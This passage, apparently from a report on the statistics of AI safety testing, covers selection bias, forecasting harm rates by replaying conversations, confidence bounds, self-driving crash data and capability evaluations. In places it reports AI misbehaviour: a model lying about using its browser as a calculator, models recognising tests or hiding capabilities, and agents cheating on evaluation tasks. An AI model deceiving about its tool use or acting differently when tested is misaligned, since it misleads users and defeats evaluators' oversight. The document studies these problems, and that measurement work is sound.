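The identity requires only that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Random selection keeps ρ extremely small, typically around 1/√N, because being harmful does not make a conversation more or less likely to enter the sample. Without random selection, nothing keeps ρ that small. The sample is then worth about as much as

s/(1 − s) × 1/ρ²

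random cases. Meng applies this to polling before the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are worth about 400 random ones.

Suppose the chat assistant has held 10 million conversations with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the company can examine only the million whose users agreed to share them. If the rate among those is 0.6 in 1,000, ρ is only about −0.004. Yet the million conversations give an estimate only about as accurate as 6,200 random ones would, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65 in 1,000, well below the true rate. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll on the 2024 US election, shows that if ρ and s stay the same, the error measured in standard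 errors grows with the square root of the sample size. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared three surveys with official figures on how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high, and the Census Household Pulse, with about 75,000, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people came much closer. A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but an error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of fewer than ten people.

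A company cannot find ρ from its test cases, because R is 1 for all of them. It needs outside information, such as the official vaccination figures. Meng suggests learning from earlier cases in which the truth later became known, as it does after an election. This works only if the error is stable. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated vaccination, while at least 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. Correcting the later surveys for the error in the early ones would usually have made them less accurate.

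### Measuring the error by replaying conversations

A developer who releases a series of models can compare the harm rate forecast for each model with the rate observed in use. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, covering 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use.

Their forecasts came from replaying users' conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next response. They drew these conversations at random and had another model grade the responses. The forecast for each behaviour was the share of responses that showed it. After the release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

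In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times greater. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 and the rate in use was 35.2.

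In the 13 cases of prohibited content where the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 (92%). Predictions based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 7. However, a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the forecasts were right in 20 and the predictions from the difficult prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were also no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

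This is still much better evidence than most developers have about their test-to-deployment error. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 also labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for each group of traditional tests. Much of the error seems fixable. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that the largest errors came mainly from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

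The comparison has some weaknesses. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. The same grader produced both the forecast and the rate in use, so the comparison could miss mistakes that the grader makes equally often in both. The team also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, which for a medical assistant might include laboratory results.

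Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better only 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of these forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in use. Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours involving tool use and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

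Neither kind of data is enough to estimate the rates of very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. The chat assistant's threshold of 1 in 1,000 is well above OpenAI's limit, but a threshold for help with a biological weapon might not be.

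### Agents that act on the world

Replaying is harder for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running code or using other tools) because each action changes what the agent sees next. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model could no longer distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones.

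In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what old records can establish about a changed agent. In one experiment, they considered adding a safety gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. Their records covered 7,200 tasks run without a gate, so they had no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. The records were consistent with a harm rate anywhere from 24% to 35% for the first of two gates, and from 10% to 45% for the second. Both ranges include the researchers' limit of 25%, so the records could not show whether either gate would meet it, and more records of the same kind would not have helped.

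They then restored the agent's saved state just before each refusal and let it continue. This gave harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% they found by running the gates live. They rejected the first gate and approved the second, using about half the computation of a live test large enough to decide on both gates.

The chat assistant's company would face a harder problem, since it wants to replace the whole model. When Zhao and colleagues tried a new model on 99 recorded tasks, it did not repeat all of the old model's actions on any of them, so the researchers could not estimate its performance from the records alone. Their method also assumes that the agent does not react to the change in advance. When they told the agent about a gate, it abandoned tasks more often than they had predicted from the records. These experiments used fairly small models in artificial settings,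 but the records would lack the same information for a larger model.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no number of repeated runs can reliably show that the change is safe if the error from an inaccurate restoration could be as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the limit.

### A tolerance budget

The same reasoning applies to the chat assistant. The company's total tolerance has to cover both sampling error and test-to-deployment error:

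sampling error + test-to-deployment error ≤ total tolerance

The company adds the two, just as it would widen an interval to allow for bias. If b is the limit on test-to-deployment error, the sample size is

n = z² × p(1 − p)/(t − b)²

The table uses a total tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000 and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Limit on test-to-deployment error (per 1,000) | Left for sampling error (per 1,000) | Conversations needed |
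|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 15,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 42,600 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 95,900 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 384,000 |
| 0.5 or more | None | No number is enough |

If the limit is 0.4 in 1,000, the company would need about 340,000 fewer conversations if it halved that limit. It might do so by collecting more realistic conversations or by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened in use.

OpenAI's results show how hard such a budget can be to meet. The errors of a simulation are factors, so the company has to multiply them instead of adding them. Suppose it replays 100,000 conversations and finds 40 harmful responses, again 0.4 in 1,000. The upper 95% bound for sampling error is 0.52 in 1,000, so the assistant meets the threshold only if the rate in use is at most 1.9 times the rate in the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the rate in use was more than 1.9 times the forecast for 5 of the 20 behaviours. If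 the company replayed a million conversations and found 400 harmful responses, it could accept a factor of 2.3, but the rates for 4 of the behaviours would still be too high.

A factor of 3.6 would have covered every behaviour except calculator hacking. With that factor, the assistant would pass only if it produced at most 18 harmful responses in 100,000. Even then, the error for medical advice would exceed the second largest of those 20 errors about 10% of the time if it were a random draw from the same distribution. If the company could reduce the factor to 2.5, the largest error that Williams and colleagues would expect from an accurate simulation, it could accept up to 29 harmful responses, so an assistant that produced 40 would still fail.

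## Confidence bounds when harms are rare

If a harm is rare, a company may only need to know that its rate is not above the threshold, which an upper confidence bound can show. It may not need a precise estimate of the rate. The number of test conversations required depends on how many harmful ones the testers find.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose testers draw n conversations at random and independently, and the harm rate is p. The probability of finding at most x harmful conversations is

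P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to x

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. This probability falls as p rises, and the exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%.

The bound is below the true rate only if the testers find so few cases that a count that low or lower has a probability of less than 5% at the true rate. Such counts occur in less than 5% of tests, so the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them.

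For 2 cases in 5,000, this gives the bound of 1.26 in 1,000, which is too high for the assistant to pass.

If the testers find no harmful conversations, only the first term of the sum remains:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n cases without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

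The company also has to allow for the harm rate being higher in use than in tests. If it may be up to three times as high, the bound on the test rate has to be at most 0.33 in 1,000, which triples the number of test conversations needed.

| Harmful conversations found | Conversations needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Needed if the rate in use may be three times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
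| 1 | 4,700 | 14,200 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 18,900 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 31,500 |

These figures assume that the company fixes the number of conversations before testing. The shortest test is the hardest to pass. An assistant with a harm rate in tests of 0.4 per 1,000 conversations would have a 30% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a harmful one, and a 3% chance of getting through 9,000.

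### What the 95% means

Because the 95% is a success rate over many tests, it does not mean that 95% of the assistants that pass are safe enough.

Suppose a company tests 100 candidate versions and releases each one that completes 3,000 conversations without harm. Ninety of them have a harm rate of 1.1 in 1,000, slightly above the threshold, and ten have a rate of 0.1 in 1,000. About 3.3 of the ninety and 7.4 of the ten will pass, so nearly a third of the released versions exceed the threshold. The method's error guarantee still holds, because each unacceptable version has less than a 5% chance of passing.

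To get a probability for one assistant, the company has to say how likely it considered each harm rate before the test. If it treated all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it could be 95% sure that the assistant's rate is below 1.26 in 1,000, which is almost exactly the same bound. But few companies would start from that assumption, which implies that, before any testing, the assistant has only a 0.1% chance of meeting the threshold.

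A bound also requires testers to count cases and harms in the same unit. Kaur describes a disclosure that Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so nobody can calculate a bound for the rate per response, which is the rate a deployment decision needs because users receive individual responses.

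### How much a clean result can change the odds

In July 2026, Kaur proposed measuring the strength of a safety test by its "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between an elevated and an acceptable harm rate for a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result for a set of prompts is a clean one, with no harmful responses. The calculation has four steps.

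1. Choose an elevated rate, such as 1 in 100, and a safer rate to compare it with. Kaur uses half the elevated rate, because safety reports most often claim a reduction of 50%.
2. Calculate the probability of a clean result at each rate. With n independent prompts, it is (1 − rate)ⁿ.
3. Divide the probability at the elevated rate by the probability at the safer rate. This is the likelihood ratio.
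4. Multiply the earlier odds that the rate is elevated by the likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio below 1 favours the safer rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the elevated one. The table applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests.

| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of exactly one harm |
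|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If a system's rate of harm is either a safer rate or an elevated one, and both are equally likely before testing, a test that finds no harms reduces the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 7% when that rate is 1 in 100, but only to 44% when it is 1 in 1,000. As harms become rarer, a clean result becomes likely at either rate, so it does less to distinguish them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the safer rate. For n prompts, its logarithm is approximately −n × (elevated rate − safer rate), which approaches zero as both rates fall. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

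Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when the elevated rate is above 1.33 in 1,000, and weaker evidence below that. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, Kaur calculates that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence (measured by the logarithm of the ratio). But as the table shows, one failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer rate in that case, because testers would expect 5.2 failures at the elevated rate and 2.6 at the safer one. A single failure counts against the system only if the elevated rate is below 2.67 in 1,000, so a clean result outweighs such a failure only when the elevated rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

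The choice of safer rate can reverse the conclusion. If the chat assistant's elevated rate is set at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the safer rate at 0.5 in 1,000, 2 harmful cases in 5,000 conversations give a likelihood ratio of 0.33, which is moderate evidence for the safer rate. If the safer rate is 0.1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1.1, so the same data slightly favour the elevated rate. A confidence bound avoids this choice, but it can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 3,000 clean conversations that satisfy the bound reduce the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 0.5 in 1,000 by a factor of only 4.5.

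### Discrimination between safe and unsafe systems

The same formula applies to testers who try to provoke harm. The result depends on how often their method succeeds against an unsafe system and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign by skilled testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence when comparing harm rates of 1 and 0.5 in 1,000.

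If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than that single one. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A high success rate is therefore not enough to show that an attack is a good test.

These success rates are hard to measure. Testers need a reference system that they know to be unsafe to find the first, and they need to know how often the campaign would succeed against an acceptable system to find the second. If the new system recognises the test and the reference system does not, the campaign will be less informative than the measured rates suggest.

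Kaur's results depend on roughly independent trials. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has completed one trial. Testers have to start again with a different expert or random seed, and carry nothing over from the first trial, to get a second. Clustered prompts cause a similar problem. Suppose 3,000 conversations consist of 300 families of ten, and all ten in a family always have the same outcome. An assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then have a 74% chance of showing no harms, compared with 5% if the conversations were independent.

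### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

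Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. The fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if its death rate matched that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly that first distance, but with paying passengers. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, calculated as if the human rate were known. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events.

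| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The evidence for common crashes is strong. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early Waymo study at 7.1 million miles had already found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. The result for serious crashes is also clear, but it depends on very few cases. Waymo classifies cases from police reports and marks one as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If two more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91%, with an interval starting at 80%.

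Waymo's mileage is still too small to support a firm conclusion about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human death rate. If one was fatal, the bound would be 1.75. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

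### Which human drivers to compare with

Even a narrow interval can mislead if the comparison is wrong. Waymo uses human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. In this comparison, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. If Waymo had used the human rate from Phoenix for all its miles, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 66% instead of 82%.

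The human injury rate also includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The intervals leave out the uncertainty in that correction, but without the correction the reduction would still be about 74%.

The unit of comparison can cause a larger error. Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes, so it compares them with the number of human-driven vehicles involved. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. The national death rate is also a rough comparison, because it counts people killed and includes motorways.

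Another objection is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This probably explains some of the reduction in injuries, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

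A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, gives some independent support. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for self-driving cars than for human drivers.

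All these comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing current drivers would reduce crashes, but it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Waymo also combines miles driven by successive versions of its software. The bound therefore applies to the average of those versions, and a new release could be better or worse. An AI developer that updates its model every few months would face the same difficulty. Waymo uses the crash data to check safety after deployment, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release a new version.

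### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

When direct counting would take too long, developers can try to get more information from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. They call the share of answers that show a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A query that produces no harmful answer in one attempt may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers.

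The method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the top 1 in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and the top 1 in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹, or 10%. In practice, the researchers transform the ten highest values with −log(−log p), fit a straight line to them, and extend the line.

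They tested this on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values.

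These results are good for such a long extrapolation, but the forecast is not a confidence bound. A valid 95% bound is too low at most 5% of the time. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the highest values. In the example above, if the second probability were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%.

To make up for having too few test queries, the method assumes that the pattern in the ten highest values continues beyond the data and that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the second assumption fails, for example because attackers adapt their queries to the model. They checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

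Other researchers have found cheaper ways to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a given query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by

probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the unsafe version

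Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the unsafe version. Its weight is the ratio of the two, 0.001. If 50 of 500 answers sampled from the unsafe version are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, which equals the original 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers on average to find one such case. In experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

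Such methods are needed because testing one answer per request can miss rare harms. Angell and colleagues gave the small open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer to each, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. But the estimate can miss some harmful answers if the unsafe version doesn't produce the same kinds as the original. Small changes in wording also shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise result for one query is a poor guide to the rate across all users.

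For still rarer events, multilevel splitting breaks one small probability into a chain of larger ones. If a model must pass six stages to produce a harmful output, and one case in ten passes each stage, the overall probability is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of small models, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the output often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A method that treated parts of the internal activity as independent tended to overestimate the probability. Splitting was usually more accurate, but it relied on an approximate model of the internal activity. The method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised heavily.

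In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful. This improved efficiency on safety tasks with both small and large models, but it still measures only the model's answers to the chosen queries.

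The chat assistant's company does not need these methods to check a threshold of 1 in 1,000, because it can run 9,000 conversations. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million clean conversations even without test-to-deployment error. A high forecast would then be a good reason to investigate before release, but a low one would be weaker evidence for release, because the forecast could be low simply because the assumed pattern does not hold.

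## Deciding whether a dangerous capability has been reached

Unlike a harm rate, which is an average over many uses, a capability threshold concerns what a system can do for someone who tries hard to get it to perform, such as a criminal who wants to break into a company's network. This effort, which evaluators call elicitation, includes writing good prompts, giving the system suitable tools and enough time and computation, and switching off safeguards that would make it refuse.

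If the chat assistant gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of 5,000 conversations, the company can weigh the harm from those two against the benefits of the rest. If the model behind the assistant breaks into a well-defended network in 2 of 5,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts gets in twice and may lose little more than computing time on the failures. A few genuine successes can therefore establish a capability. Failures are harder to interpret, because the system may lack the capability or the testers may not have found how to use it.

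### Elicitation error

Elicitation error is the difference between the success rate that a skilled and determined user could get from a system and the rate that the testers' methods would give on average. If c is the first of these rates, a the elicitation error and s the sampling error, then

observed success rate = c − a + s

More attempts with the same prompts and tools reduce s but leave a unchanged, so elicitation error is a form of test-to-deployment error. Unlike most such errors, it has a known direction, because weak elicitation can only make a system look less capable than it is, whereas sampling error can go in either direction. An interval that extends 10 points on each side of the observed rate hides this, because it implies that a large underestimate is no more likely than a large overestimate.

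In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do the task. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. Its performance was still rising when the runs reached their limit on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so a larger budget might have turned some of the seven failures into successes. The failures are therefore weak evidence about how often an attacker with more money would fail.

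A model might also hide what it can do, for instance because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

Developers can use either a rule-in test or a rule-out test as the criterion. Under a rule-in test, the developer adds safeguards only if the results show that the system has reached the threshold. Under a rule-out test, the developer adds safeguards unless the results show that the system is below the threshold. Choosing between them is the same as choosing the null hypothesis for a harm rate, but elicitation error makes the choice matter more.

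### A capability ruled in

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a much clearer result. Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview attacked, and its builders did not plant a weakness for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

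*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. If the runs were independent, the lower 95% bounds on their success rates are 78% and 76%. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's bound to 66%.

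These bounds apply only to repeated attacks on this network under the same conditions, because twelve runs against one network do not measure how success would vary across different networks. The conditions also favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could do with them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

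A rule-in test can therefore also be wrong, if the task is easier than the real one or the system finds a way to cheat. Switching off the safeguards is not such an error, because the test was meant to measure capability. The result establishes that both models can find and carry out an attack on a hardened network when nobody is defending it and they start with some extra access. They might not succeed against a company with an alert security team.

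That is still strong evidence for a decision about safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker could afford many attempts. Constantin reports that the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Two models passed the test, which shows that the task is feasible and makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. If no system had passed, those failures might have meant that the test was broken or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol might still have needed different tools or a larger budget. Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails ten independent attempts could have a success rate as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound).

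### A capability that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but applied them because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

Part of the evidence came from a human-uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Small groups of participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reported average scores of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% in the control group, each plus or minus 13 points, a ratio of 2.53.

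The ratio is too uncertain to report to two decimal places. If the 13 points are 95% margins, a rough calculation gives a range of about 1.4 to 4.4. A developer with a threshold of threefold uplift then couldn't tell whether the capability had been reached. Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group's score, because 13 points is about half of 25% but only a fifth of 63%.

The interval also leaves out elicitation error, since people with more practice or time might get more out of the model than the participants did. But someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out, so the trial might exaggerate the practical danger. Anthropic's decision was reasonable because it depended on what the evidence could rule out, whereas under a rule-in test the same trial would have been a reason to wait.

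Anthropic's current policy requires the company to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and also to publish risk reports. In these reports, the company argues how likely catastrophic harm is, given what its models can do, how they tend to behave and what safeguards are in place. The August 2026 report describes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

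### METR's time horizon

Some capability thresholds concern how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. The nonprofit METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent would have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR pays experts to complete tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
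2. It tries out tools and settings for the agent on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set.
3. It checks whether the agent cheated or ran out of tokens.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls with length. If t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on 3-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 48-hour tasks.

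A model could be dangerous even on tasks beyond its 50% horizon, because it can try them repeatedly. If each attempt at a 48-hour task has a 20% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. But a model often fails repeatedly at the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would clearly have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

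The estimates have become less precise as agents have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the model solved so many of the others that the data hardly showed where it would start to fail. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by Understanding AI. If a policy required added safeguards at a 24-hour horizon, this measurement could not settle whether the model had reached it.

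METR had already enlarged its test in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). That narrowed the intervals, but by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The intervals also leave out part of the uncertainty. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times makes the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28%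 to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the method is better at showing a trend than at deciding whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A developer cannot assume that a threshold at half the dangerous horizon always leaves the same margin in capability.

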